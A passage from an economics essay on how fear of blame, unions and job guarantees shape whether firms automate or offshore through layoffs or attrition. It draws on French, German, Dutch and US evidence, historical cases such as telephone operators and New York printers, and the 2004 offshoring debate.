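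The effect again depended on visibility. In self-centred *départements*, the share of fixed-term contracts fell by 3.67 percentage points per 100 km from headquarters at highly visible companies, but showed no clear change at less visible ones. Bassanini and colleagues also knew where the chief executive lived for 2,169 companies. Among those companies, the share fell with distance in self-centred *départements* only if the chief executive lived within 50 km of headquarters. Executives who live farther away are subject to the same law, but have less reason to fear their neighbours' disapproval.

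Poor supervision alone cannot explain this result, since it should make fixed-term contracts more common at distant sites, as they were in outward-looking *départements*. The study of contracts is therefore better evidence for social pressure than the study of dismissals, because poor supervision and social pressure would both lead to more dismissals far from headquarters. Companies might use short contracts near headquarters to try people out for responsible jobs, but they would presumably do so whatever the area's voting habits. Local hiring subsidies are an unlikely explanation because the total number of hires did not vary with distance.

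Even so, nobody asked the chief executives why they chose these contracts or measured what the neighbours thought, and the 2021 article calls its evidence indirect. The records may also understate how often companies avoided permanent hires, because they leave out agency temps, who can serve the same purpose.

### What newspapers report

Bassanini and colleagues cite a count of German newspaper articles as evidence that few outsiders notice how companies hire. Heinz and Swinnen (2013), in *Media Bias in Economic News*, examined every article about companies in Germany creating or cutting jobs that *Die Welt*, a leading national newspaper, published between December 2000 and September 2008. More than ten times as many articles reported cuts as reported new jobs. Per job, cuts received more than 20 times as many articles. Unemployment fell over the period, so a worsening economy does not explain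 the difference. Other leading German newspapers showed a similar gap.

Job cuts may get more coverage than hiring both because editors prefer bad news and because companies tend to cut jobs in large batches and add them a few at a time. Norges Bank's *Do economic news outlets prefer bad news?* describes an analysis of nearly 40 years of American newspapers. Their apparent preference for bad news about unemployment disappeared once the researchers allowed for newspapers looking ahead and for unemployment rising quickly and falling slowly. The analysis concerned the national economy, not individual companies, but it suggests that suddenness attracts some of the coverage. That would help explain why hiring freezes, which remove jobs gradually, get so little publicity.

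Social media can spread blame beyond the town where a company has its headquarters. In *Don't Downsize This! Social Reactions to Mass Dismissals on Twitter*, Bassanini, Caroli and colleagues (2025) examined large restructurings that companies announced in Britain between 2013 and 2018. Negative reactions to job cuts were four times as large as positive reactions to new jobs, and they were associated with significant falls in the companies' market value. If the reactions caused those falls, shareholders bear some of the cost, but investors and Twitter users may both have been reacting to the same bad news about the company.

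### When the work does not come back

Neither French study recorded whether companies introduced machines. The model of dismissals can still apply to automation, because it does not depend on why a worker has become unprofitable. If neighbours object to all dismissals alike, a chief executive should hesitate to dismiss workers whether a slump or software has made them surplus.

But software, unlike a slump, usually reduces the need for a worker permanently. In the earlier example, blame lowered the output below which the plant would dismiss a worker from €25,000 to €14,000, largely because the plant expected to need that worker again within a couple of years. If the bad times are permanent, λ₂ is zero and this threshold becomes w − r(c + b), which is €39,000 without blame and €38,000 with it, so blame protects very few workers. Keeping a surplus worker through a short slump can be cheaper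 than a dismissal, but keeping one indefinitely rarely is. The French results mix temporary and lasting causes, so they may overstate how much local blame would restrain automation.

The model leaves out people who quit. Including them makes the restraint stronger, because attrition gives a company that fears blame more reason to wait. If 12% of workers leave each year, a company that keeps a surplus worker does so for about eight years on average instead of forever, and the bar becomes €36,600 without blame and €33,200 with it. The company would still dismiss a worker whom software had left with almost nothing to do, unless it could find that person other work.

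The French data do not show companies using attrition in this way. If companies had shrunk sites near headquarters by not replacing people who left, hiring there should have been lower, but total hiring did not vary with distance from headquarters. However, the difference in dismissals was so small that a matching difference in hiring could easily have gone undetected.

The model of contracts applies to automation more directly. A manager who expects software to take over a job within a few years is in effect assigning it a high γ, and so has reason to avoid an open-ended contract even before the software works. Fear of blame adds to that reason, and could lead the manager to offer a fixed-term contract or, where AI can already do the work, to use AI so that there is nobody to dismiss later. In that case, the blame attached to dismissals would speed up automation, because it makes permanent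 employees less attractive than the alternatives.

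## Telephone exchanges, docks, newspapers and factory robots: who lost work in earlier automation

In four earlier episodes, unlike in the French records, machines clearly took over people's work. Dial telephones replaced switchboard operators, new ways of handling cargo replaced dockers, computers replaced typesetters, and robots replaced factory workers. The episodes differ in whether existing workers or new entrants lost out, and in whether anyone's fear of layoffs slowed adoption of the machines.

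### Telephone operators, 1920–1940

In the early 1900s, an operator connected every telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves through mechanical switches at the exchange. AT&T, which ran most of the American network through its regional Bell companies, began to adopt dial service in the late 1910s, and by 1940, 60% of Bell telephones had it. AT&T was the country's largest employer in the early 1920s, and operators, nearly all of them women, made up about half its workforce.

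Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed to dial by 1940. In cities of this size, the telephone company usually converted everyone at once, in a "cutover" that took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare the change in employment after each cutover with the change over the same years in similar cities that still had switchboards.

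To find out what happened to the incumbents, they had to follow individual women from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their names when they married. They solved the problem with family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, and traced about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. A cutover changed the operators' prospects ten years later by the following amounts, in percentage points:

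| Age before the cutover | Still a telephone operator | Still in paid work | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −4.1 | +7.4 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | −2.6 | +12.5 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | −6.6 | +9.0 |

The effects on paid work are statistically uncertain for the two younger groups. The machine did most of an operator's job, but the losses may look small because only about a quarter of operators would still have been in the job ten years later without a cutover. The rest would have married, changed jobs or stopped work for other reasons. The cutover mainly hurt the minority who would have made a career of it, most of whom were older. Some moved to other cities, which surprised Feigenbaum and Gross because few people at the time expected women to have long careers.

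Far fewer young women became operators after a cutover to dial service. The number of young, white, American-born women in the job fell by 50% to 80% (AT&T hired no black operators until after 1940). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that dial service removed about two-thirds of operators' job opportunities. Yet young women in these cities were as likely to be in work as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed any, and more worked in restaurants. The youngest did slightly worse, entering occupations that paid about 2% less on average.

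This result is less certain than the fall in the number of operators. The data barely rule out the possibility that every lost operator's job left one more young woman without work. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after cutovers. How well entrants coped therefore seems to have depended on whether other employers wanted to hire them.

Whether incumbents or entrants lost more depends on whether one counts the people affected or the harm to each. An exchange with 100 operators and 40% annual turnover hires 40 women a year. If dial service removes 80 of the posts, at most 80 incumbents lose their jobs, but the exchange hires 32 fewer women each year, or 320 over a decade. However, an entrant could train as a typist instead, while an incumbent of 35 had spent years learning a skill that employers no longer needed.

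The study's national figures show that telephone operators became older as a group. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone company operators fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from 74,000 to 110,000. Some of that rise came from women who were 25 in 1930 and stayed in the job, and the Depression also reduced hiring. But dial exchanges still needed people to handle long-distance calls and enquiries, and this harder work went to experienced operators.

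### How the Bell companies handled the cutovers

High turnover did not allow the Bell companies to automate by attrition alone, because an exchange needed its full staff until the minute the engineers cut the wires. AT&T's internal memos put operator turnover at up to 40% a year, and a cutover took two or three years to prepare. At that rate, two years without hiring would have reduced the number of operators by 64% and three years by 78%, close to the 80% reduction that AT&T expected in large cities. But since an exchange had to stay fully staffed, it could avoid layoffs only by finding the operators other work or filling vacancies with people who knew the job would soon end.

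Telephone companies asked local businesses to help find jobs for displaced operators. A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, said they did so because the operators were a "large enough group to be of public interest". The Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities, and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

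Concern for public opinion thus affected how the companies treated operators, but there is little sign that it delayed automation. Operators kept their jobs for decades after the technology arrived (Price 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*), a delay that Feigenbaum and Gross attribute to engineering and cost. Nearly everything else AT&T did depended on how operators switched calls, so the company had to reorganise around the new equipment first, and even then the equipment paid for itself only in larger markets.

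Feigenbaum and Gross found that, among cities of similar size and income, those whose operators had formed a union by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. The proportion of young working women who were operators made no clear difference. If fear of an outcry over lost jobs had held AT&T back, it should have waited longest in cities where operators were numerous or well organised. These comparisons would not detect a fear that was equally strong everywhere. AT&T did have reason to care about politicians, because it often asked local regulators to approve higher telephone rates when it introduced dial service. But it went ahead even though newspapers reported nearly every switch to dial and many discussed what would happen to the operators.

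### Dockers on the Pacific coast

Dockworkers on the American West Coast could slow mechanisation themselves. Their contract and customs limited how much cargo a sling could carry, set the size of work gangs and required some cargo to be handled more than once. Employers had little reason to buy a machine that needed five men if the rules made them pay for ten.

In October 1960 the dockers' union agreed to remove these restrictions. The first part of the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) covered sling loads, multiple handling and gang sizes, and the second set up a fund for the workers. Employers would no longer have to use "unnecessary men", according to a passage quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. In exchange, they guaranteed employment for the existing workforce and raised wages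 and benefits considerably, according to Labor Arts, a labour history website.

The guarantee excluded some men who already worked on the docks. "A men" were full members of the union, had first choice of the available work and could claim all the agreement's benefits. "B men" were only partly registered and worked when there were not enough A men. They kept their ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but could not claim the agreement's new ones, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an encyclopaedia article. So some existing dockers, like anyone who might have become a docker later, bore the risk of mechanisation without sharing in the compensation.

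The compensation ended up being more of a bonus than insurance. The ports were busy in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and presumably few dockers ran short of work. By 1966 the fund contained $13 million, and the union voted to pay $1,200 to each of the 10,000 full-time dockers on the coast, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The next contract dropped the guarantee of a 35-hour week. Members had not needed that guarantee during the boom, but they might need it later, when shipping containers had spread.

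The trade publication Air Freight News (2023) reports that West Coast ports profited more from mechanisation and containers than ports on the East and Gulf coasts, where unions resisted automation. The comparison suggests that job guarantees can speed up automation by removing workers' reason to obstruct it. The evidence is weak, though, because trade with Asia was growing quickly and would have helped the West Coast ports under almost any contract.

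### Printers in New York

New York's newspaper printers held out longer. They set type on Linotypes, machines that cast each line in metal, and feared that computers would make their trade useless. *The New York Times* first planned to computerise its typesetting in 1964. The city's papers had recently been through a 114-day strike, and in 1965 they bargained away the right to introduce new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. The *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, but the union demanded half of the savings in wages. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine rather than pay, Time's *Unions* reported.

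The union's position weakened once newspapers could print without its members. When it struck the *Daily News* in May 1974, the paper still produced two million copies a day, according to History of Information. The union's leader, Bertram Powers, nevertheless obtained an unusually generous settlement that July. It guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to the same source. The eleven-year contract gave the publishers the right to automate fully. Members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, which Time's *The Press* described as a vote to "radically shrink" their own branch of the union.

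The *Times* printed its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978, four years after the agreement. It must have gone on paying many of its printers long after that, because their jobs were guaranteed for life. A printer aged 40 in 1974 could have stayed until he turned 65 in 1999. If 5% of those remaining had left each year, about 660 of the 810 guaranteed printers at the *Times* would still have been there when the last Linotype stopped, and their original number would not have halved until 1988. Buy-outs could have sped this up, but only if the printers accepted them.

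Fear of layoffs, mainly among printers, delayed automation at New York newspapers by about a decade. The publishers waited because the union could stop their papers from appearing or demand a large part of the savings. A strike costs a newspaper sales and advertising the same day, whereas public disapproval of a layoff may cost it very little. The delay is therefore evidence of the bargaining power of workers who could not yet be replaced, rather than of the effect of reputation.

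Like a hiring freeze, the agreement also put the burden on people who had not yet been hired. No serving printer had to lose a job, but the publishers had no reason to train young people who might have learned the trade, and those young people had no vote on the contract.

Huetsch, an economist, finds a similar pattern across American local labour markets since 1980. Where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions, employment and wages fell more for the young relative to the old. Huetsch argues that unions make it costlier to cut existing staff, so employers reduce hiring instead. They start before the machines arrive, because they expect to need fewer people later and don't want recruits they cannot easily dismiss. Total employment in the exposed occupations also fell faster in the more unionised places, so protecting existing staff may have hastened the loss of jobs.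 Fear of blame could have the same effect, as it might in the French companies that preferred fixed-term contracts near their headquarters.

### Robots in Germany

German manufacturers installed many industrial robots between 1994 and 2014, and entrants bore most of the cost. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, compared districts that were more and less exposed to robots. They did not count the robots in each district. Instead they used a shift-share measure, which predicts a district's exposure from its mix of industries:

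exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs) × (robots added nationally per worker in that industry)

Suppose carmakers employ 20% of a district's workers and add 100 robots for every 1,000 of their workers nationally, while other industries add none. The district's exposure is then 20 robots per 1,000 workers. This measure does not depend on how a particular factory is doing, so a struggling plant that buys robots and dismisses people for the same reason will not create a false link between robots and job losses.

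Districts more exposed to robots lost manufacturing jobs and gained as many in services. Existing workers who were more exposed were more likely to stay with their employers than similar workers who were less exposed, often because they took on new tasks in the same plant. The loss of manufacturing jobs came entirely from fewer new jobs for young people, according to *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier version of the study. Dauth and colleagues also report that more young people chose university over vocational training.

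Keeping a job did not protect everyone's pay. In *German Robots*, another early version, Dauth and colleagues found that incumbents had more job security but lower wages, especially medium-skilled machine operators. In the published article, they stress that the new jobs inside plants were better by several measures. Both can be true if some machine operators moved into better jobs while others accepted less money to stay, but the German results are better evidence that incumbents stayed with their employers than that they were unharmed.

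### Automation in the Netherlands

Existing employees were less secure in the Netherlands. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used companies' own records of their automation spending in every private industry except finance. Companies tend to spend little on automation in most years and a great deal in one. The study followed people who already worked at a company when that surge in spending came, and compared their employment over time with that of similar workers.

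After a burst of automation, incumbent workers became more likely to leave the company. Over the next five years they lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings on average, or €3,600 for someone who had earned €40,000. Nearly all of the loss came from working fewer days; an earlier version of the study, *Automatic Reaction*, found little change in wage rates. The average includes people who stayed and lost nothing, so those who left must have lost considerably more. Losses were larger among older workers and at smaller companies. Spending on computers, as distinct from automation, caused no such losses.

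Bessen and colleagues found that automation at Dutch companies displaced far fewer people than the mass layoffs in earlier research, and did so more gradually. They counted all departures, including resignations, and some workers may have quit because they saw automation coming. But affected workers spent fewer days in work, which is not usual for people who leave voluntarily for better jobs, so many of the departures were probably unwelcome. A company can evidently displace existing staff a few at a time, without the publicity of a mass layoff.

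### Why the German and Dutch results differ

The two studies measure different things, but that probably doesn't explain why they disagree. Acemoglu et al. (2025) note that companies that adopt robots are often more productive to begin with and may grow at their rivals' expense, so a study of adopters alone can miss jobs lost elsewhere in the industry. This problem affects the Dutch study much more than the German one, which also covers rivals. But it would make automation look less harmful to Dutch workers, and the Dutch study found worse results for workers than the German one did. The German measure could understate some losses, because many people in an exposed district do not work for a company that has just automated, but this could hardly make a loss of security look like a gain.

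The type of technology is a more promising explanation. The German study concerns industrial robots in factories, which leave work for people who can set up, supervise and repair them. The Dutch study covers all kinds of automation, including in services, where displaced workers may have less left to do. In *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen and colleagues found that companies that automated grew faster than others overall, but their employment growth slowed markedly around the time of each burst of automation. Growing companies should find it easier to move people to other posts, so incumbent Dutch workers might have fared even worse at companies with no other work to offer.

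Firm size probably matters too. A car plant with 5,000 workers and 8% attrition has 400 departures a year, so it can move workers whose tasks have been automated into the jobs that others leave. A firm with 20 workers has one or two departures a year, and those may be in sales when the surplus worker is in the warehouse. This difference fits the larger losses at small Dutch companies, and attrition would help large German manufacturers protect their staff without slowing their adoption of robots.

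German employers may also have had stronger reasons to avoid dismissals, because manufacturing has well-established unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent a plant's staff. If Huetsch's argument about adjustment costs applies there, these institutions would shift the burden onto entrants, which would fit the German figures. But Dutch law also makes dismissal difficult, so legal protection alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Neither study measured whether managers feared bad publicity.

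The effects of generative AI have so far been closer to the German pattern in at least one setting. A study of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, at 5,414 companies found fewer hires and no rise in departures.

### The case for automating gradually

Attrition is an attractive way to replace workers with machines, because people already in a job generally find it harder to change course than people just starting out. Among the telephone operators, the oldest were the most likely to leave work altogether, while later cohorts were as likely to be employed as before. Young Germans could respond to robots by choosing a different education, which a 50-year-old machinist could not easily do.

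In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) make a more general argument for slowing such changes. When workers need time to move to other occupations, a gradual change does less harm than a sudden one, which leaves many of them competing for too few jobs. They show that a government can raise welfare by temporarily taxing the new technology, which delays its adoption while people adjust. Their formulas account for the possibility that a tax makes workers less eager to move, and for existing benefits that cushion the loss. They applied the approach to the automation of routine jobs, to rising imports from China and to Colombia's removal of trade barriers in 1990, which they think should have been slower.

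Suppose, as a simplified example, that machines could take over 500 jobs today, and that 100 of the workers retire or find other work each year. If employers automate at once, 500 people are out of work in the first year, 400 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,500 person-years without work. If employers automate only as people leave, nobody is out of work, but people spend 1,500 person-years doing what machines could have done more cheaply.

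If each year out of work costs a worker €30,000 and a machine saves €10,000 a year per job, waiting costs employers €15 million and saves workers €45 million. If the machine saves €35,000, waiting costs employers €52.5 million, and automating at once and compensating the workers in full would be cheaper. Gradual automation is therefore most attractive when machines are only a little better than the people they replace. The comparison also assumes that nobody would compensate the workers if automation went ahead at once. Employers seldom volunteer compensation, and the dockers and printers received it because they could obstruct the introduction of the machines.

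A hiring freeze prompted by fear of bad publicity has an effect similar to the tax, but only where workers leave more slowly than the technology could replace them. Otherwise the freeze gives workers at other employers no extra time to adjust, and the argument for it depends entirely on whether people entering the workforce can find other work.

### The people who were never hired

The main objection to attrition is that it moves the loss to people who take no part in the bargaining. The New York printers' vote was nearly unanimous partly because the people who would lose most from the end of the trade were still at school. Dockers with full membership shared $12 million, while the B men could not claim the fund's benefits and future dockers were not yet a group that could claim anything. An employer who fears a strike or an angry town has strong reason to satisfy current workers at the expense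 of new ones, whether or not the new ones can bear the loss more easily.

Supporters of attrition can argue that losing an opportunity usually does less harm than losing a career. The telephone evidence supports this, but operators were only about 2% of working women, and offices were hiring many typists at the time. New entrants lose little only while comparable jobs are available. If the same technology removes several kinds of entry-level job at once, or arrives in a recession, a hiring freeze could leave many young people without a first job, while each employer could truthfully say it had dismissed nobody.

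Attrition can also start too early. Employers who expect machines to take over may stop recruiting years beforehand, as Huetsch describes. If the machines then arrive late or work poorly, new workers will have missed out on jobs that still needed people. Employers would probably want better evidence if they had to dismiss someone instead.

Entrants also need to know which jobs are disappearing so they can train for others. The public knew when a city's telephone exchange was automated, so a girl leaving school there had good reason not to count on a career at the switchboard. Young Germans evidently noticed the change in manufacturing, since they altered their choice of education. But when companies leave posts unfilled without announcing it, school-leavers may spend years training for jobs that employers have already decided not to fill.

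## Offshoring of American office work, 2003–2005

Companies that moved office work abroad had much the same choice as companies that automate it. They could lay off their American staff, or keep them and hire abroad whenever someone left or the business grew. Moving work to another country, whether to the company's own employees or to a supplier, is called offshoring. American manufacturers had done it for decades. By 2003, cheap communications had made it practical to answer calls and write software in India, where wages were much lower. American employment had not yet recovered from the 2001 recession, and offshoring became one of the main economic issues of the 2004 presidential election.

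### The campaign

John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, attacked "Benedict Arnold" companies and chief executives who sent jobs abroad, likening them to the American general who defected to the British in the War of Independence. By August he had softened his position, conceding that offshoring was inevitable and promising to abolish tax rules that rewarded it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Stung by Work Sent Overseas* (2004).

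In February 2004 Gregory Mankiw, the economist who chaired President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, said that outsourcing was "probably a plus for the economy in the long run". He was applying the standard argument for free trade to services. Americans gain if they can buy a service more cheaply from abroad and use their own labour for something else. Democrats attacked him, and so did Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House. Mankiw wrote to Hastert that he had not meant to praise the loss of American jobs. His argument was about the country as a whole, and a 50-year-old programmer whose occupation was moving to Bangalore could still end up worse off.

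Many state governments were also offshoring work, at first without knowing it. They had hired American contractors to run electronic food-stamp payments, and the contractors had put the call centres abroad. Pew Charitable Trusts cites a count of 42 states that paid for foreign call centres this way. *The Offshoring of American Government* (Zuckerman, 2008) describes California's welfare hotline in 2004, where callers could press one for English and reach a worker in India, or two for Spanish and reach a worker in Mexico.

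### Many bills, few laws

State legislators introduced four bills on offshoring in 2003 and more than 100 in each of the next two years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Offshore Outsourcing* (2006). Eleven became law, in nine states. Congress considered more than 20 bills and had passed none by February 2006.

Most of the eleven laws were weak. New Jersey prohibited contractors from doing state work abroad, but Tennessee only allowed its agencies to prefer suppliers that used American workers for call centres and data entry. North Carolina's preference for local products and services applied only if their price and quality were no worse, according to Reason Foundation's *Annual Privatization Report 2005* (2005). One of Colorado's two laws concerned agricultural products. None of the eleven laws stopped a private company from moving its own work abroad.

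Legislators often lost interest in restricting offshoring when they saw the price. Kansas dropped a ban on foreign food-stamp call centres after learning that it would raise the cost of the service by 40%. The governors of Massachusetts, Maryland and California vetoed bills against offshoring. States that did bring work home paid a lot for each job. North Carolina spent $1.2 million to bring 34 call-centre jobs back from India, about $35,000 each. Indiana cancelled a $15 million contract with Tata, an Indian technology company whose bid was $8.1 million below the next one. By one estimate, that cost taxpayers $162,000 for each of about 50 jobs. These figures come from the Reason Foundation, which campaigns for more government outsourcing, but they explain why few of the many politicians who condemned offshoring banned it.

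### The IBM documents

On 19 January 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal IBM documents about moving programming jobs abroad, including a memo advising managers how to break the news to the employees affected. The same day, The Fulcrum's blog post *More High-Tech Offshoring* (2004) reproduced some of the memo's advice, which included "Do not be transparent regarding the purpose/intent" and never using the terms "On-shore" and "Off-shore". The memo also suggested that personnel and communications staff first "sanitize" anything managers wrote to employees.

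Whoever wrote the memo evidently expected the subject to cause trouble. The published passages do not show how senior the writer was, whether managers followed the advice, or whose anger IBM feared. Because the memo was about talking to the people whose jobs were moving, it may have been meant to prevent resignations and disputes as much as to protect IBM's public image.

IBM's internal documents put the hourly cost of a programmer with no more than five years' experience at $12.50 in China and $56 in the United States, according to Information Age's *IBM*. The difference is $87,000 per programmer over a working year of 2,000 hours. *Internal IBM memos reveal plans to move thousands of jobs offshore* (2004) points out that the Chinese figure was an internal billing rate, not a wage, and an analyst quoted by Information Age thought real savings from offshoring were usually far smaller than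 such comparisons suggest. IBM itself forecast savings of $168 million a year by 2006. Bad publicity would have had to cost it a comparable sum to make the plan unprofitable.

The number of American jobs that IBM expected to move abroad fell during 2004. Earlier leaked documents had identified about 4,700 programming jobs that could go abroad, though IBM planned to tell only about 900 of those employees in the first half of the year, according to CBS News' *IBM To Move Jobs Overseas*. In January, IBM planned to move 3,000 jobs that year. By July, a person familiar with the plans expected about 2,000 American workers to lose their jobs to offshoring, Rediff reported.

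The uproar over the January leak may have contributed to the reduction, but IBM's business was also improving. IndustryWeek's *IBM's Offshoring Adventure* (2004) links the change to higher earnings and growth forecasts, and IBM was increasing employment for the first time in three years. A growing company has more vacancies for people whose work has moved offshore. IBM expected those people to take a "comparable job", possibly at lower pay, and dismissed them if they refused.

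IBM also planned to add 15,000 jobs worldwide in 2004, about two-thirds of them outside the United States. Those roughly 10,000 foreign jobs were more than three times the number it had planned to move from America. Many would have been abroad anyway, because IBM had customers all over the world. But if IBM would once have created some of them at home, it was offshoring work without dismissing anyone, and its managers had no awkward news to give employees.

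### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics could count

Nobody knew how many jobs were moving abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already ran a survey of mass layoffs, and in January 2004 it added questions about where the work had gone. For a job to appear in the figures as moved abroad, several things had to happen:

1. At least 50 people from one establishment, meaning a single physical location, claimed unemployment benefit within five weeks.
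2. At least 50 of its workers were out of their jobs for more than 30 days.
3. A state official contacted the employer, who gave a reason for the layoff other than seasonal work or a vacation period.
4. The employer said that the layoff included moving work to another of its own sites or to another company, that the new location was outside the United States, and how many of the job losses resulted from the move.

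The first results, for January to March 2004, appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs Associated with Domestic and Overseas Relocations, First Quarter 2004* (2004). Of 239,361 workers who lost their jobs in large layoffs lasting more than 30 days, 4,633 (1.9%) did so because their work had moved abroad. More than twice as many, 9,985, lost their jobs because the work had moved elsewhere in the United States. Manufacturing accounted for 65% of the workers affected by relocations of either kind, so few of them were the programmers and call-centre staff whom the politicians were arguing about.

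The Bureau stated plainly that the figures did not include layoffs of fewer than 50 people, or cases in which companies started or transferred work elsewhere without layoffs. Suppose a bank has 1,000 programmers at one American site and wants 300 more of its programming jobs to be in India. Even if everyone it lays off claims benefit and the bank answers every question honestly, the count depends entirely on its method:

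| How the bank does it | Time needed | Jobs counted as moved abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Lays off 300 people at once | None | 300 |
| Lays off up to 40 people every two months | 14 months | 0 |
| Hires in India when Americans leave, at 12% a year | 2.8 years | 0 |
| Keeps its American staff and puts all growth, at 10% a year, in India | 2.8 years | 0 |

A company could also lay off 40 people at each of many sites on the same day without appearing in the figures. Moving staff into lower-paid jobs, as IBM hoped to do, would not appear either, because those staff would not have left the company.

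The survey also relied on employers to answer candidly. In 7.2% of large layoffs, the employer refused to take part. Other employers may have given incomplete answers, since a company that tells its managers to hide the purpose of a move from staff has little reason to explain it to a state official.

The count was therefore a minimum, and perhaps a very low one. At the first quarter's rate, about 18,500 jobs a year would have moved abroad through large layoffs in all industries. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group that defended offshoring, estimated that 104,000 computer programming and other high-tech jobs alone had gone abroad in 2003. The years and definitions differ, but quiet offshoring could easily account for a gap that large.

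Automation was even harder to find in the survey. Employers could give it as a reason for a layoff, but the Bureau withheld the number because it did not meet disclosure standards, which usually means that there were too few cases to keep the employers anonymous. Subtracting the published reasons from the total leaves seven layoffs, involving 1,856 people, shared between automation and three other withheld reasons. Automation can therefore have been the stated reason for at most four of the 1,204 large layoffs that quarter. Employers attributed 162 to reorganisation, which may have included new machines, and gave no reason for 115. The low count is not evidence that automation was rare, because the survey would not have included a company that automated by attrition.

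The Bureau's archive of these reports, *Extended Mass Layoffs Archived News Releases*, ends in 2013. Recent proposals to make companies report job losses caused by AI face the same difficulty if a layoff triggers the reporting requirement.

### What offshoring cost a president

In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) measured whether voters punished the president for jobs lost to foreign competition. He used applications to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs this way. Between 1996 and 2004, 22,287 applications covered 2.1 million workers in just over half of American counties. Because each application came from a particular workplace, Margalit could compare changes in the president's vote between counties with many such losses and counties with few, while allowing for differences in unemployment, income and population.

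In the main estimate for 2004, each additional 1% of a county's workforce covered by applications for retraining and income support reduced President Bush's share of the vote by about 0.09 percentage points. In a county where 5% of workers were covered, Bush would have lost a little over 0.4 points. Voters reacted substantially more to jobs lost to foreign competition, and especially to offshoring, than to other job losses. The effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the workers for the aid.

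Trade-related job losses reduced Bush's national vote share by about 0.2 percentage points, according to the study as quoted by Good Authority. That figure includes the votes he lost because the job losses raised local unemployment. That was about 180,000 votes, or one for every 7.1 jobs lost, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a summary from the journal's publisher. Bush won by about three million votes, so the penalty was small, though a president might reasonably worry about losing votes in a close state.

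The study is a better guide to factories than to offices. Makers of electronic components, clothing and vehicles were among the largest sources of applications, and a company that hired its new programmers in India would not have displaced anyone who could apply. The votes also measure harm to the president rather than to the employer. A company would be harmed only if politicians responded by taking away contracts or passing laws, which they seldom did in 2004.

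Ordinary layoffs seem to have different political effects. In *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026) collected about 85,000 notices that larger American employers had to file before plant closings and mass layoffs. Using elections from 1996 to 2024, they compared counties with recent, sizeable layoff announcements to similar counties in the same state without them. After an announcement, Republican votes fell by 0.32% of the county's adult citizens and Democratic votes rose by 0.18%. This moved the gap between the parties half a percentage point towards the Democrats, whichever party was in office. They found no clear loss of support for incumbents and no detectable change in who won.

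The shift came mostly from changes in who turned out rather than people switching parties. It was about as large with manufacturing excluded, so layoffs in offices and shops have political effects too. But if voters blame the government mainly for offshoring, a president seeking re-election has more reason to pressure employers about offshoring than about layoffs in general.

### Trade, technology and the same closed factory

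Counties that lose jobs to trade differ from other counties in many ways, but an experiment can keep the job losses the same and change only the cause. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, did this in a 2018 online survey of Americans and analysed 5,685 responses. Most respondents read an invented news article about the planned closure of a clothing factory with 900 jobs. The article gave one of six causes, chosen at random, and always ended with a worker describing the devastating consequences. A control group read about the same factory's plans for the year, with no job losses.

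Respondents then chose what the federal government should do: nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports. After adjustment for differences between respondents, the shares that chose import restrictions were:

| Cause of the closure | Wanted to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| Automation and other new technology | 14% |
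| Fall in demand | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 29% |

Articles about moving the work to Cambodia raised support for import restrictions by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for automation. The articles about France and Cambodia differed only in the name of the country. In the publisher's summary of his study, Margalit suggests that offshoring may have a larger effect because it gives voters a recognisable "villain", a foreign country. Automation gives them no foreign country to blame, though they could presumably blame the executives who buy the machines.

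People wanted some government action whatever had closed the factory, and the cause mainly changed which action they wanted. The share who wanted the government to do nothing fell from 19% by 6 to 13 points after every kind of closure, and Di Tella and Rodrik describe the differences between causes as small. Import restrictions are an obvious response to offshoring but an odd one to automation, and respondents could not choose a tax on machines or a ban on dismissals. The experiment therefore does not show that people mind automation only a quarter as much as offshoring.

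Responses depended heavily on political loyalty. Closures caused by trade raised support for import restrictions by 33 points among people who had supported Donald Trump in 2016 and by 9 points among supporters of Hillary Clinton. When technology caused the closure, support rose by 8 points among Trump's supporters and hardly moved among Clinton's. Respondents were judging what the government should do about an imaginary factory, so those who wanted no import restrictions may still have thought badly of the company. They answered several years before AI could do much office work, so later polls about AI layoffs are a better guide to current opinion.

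### How much the backlash changed

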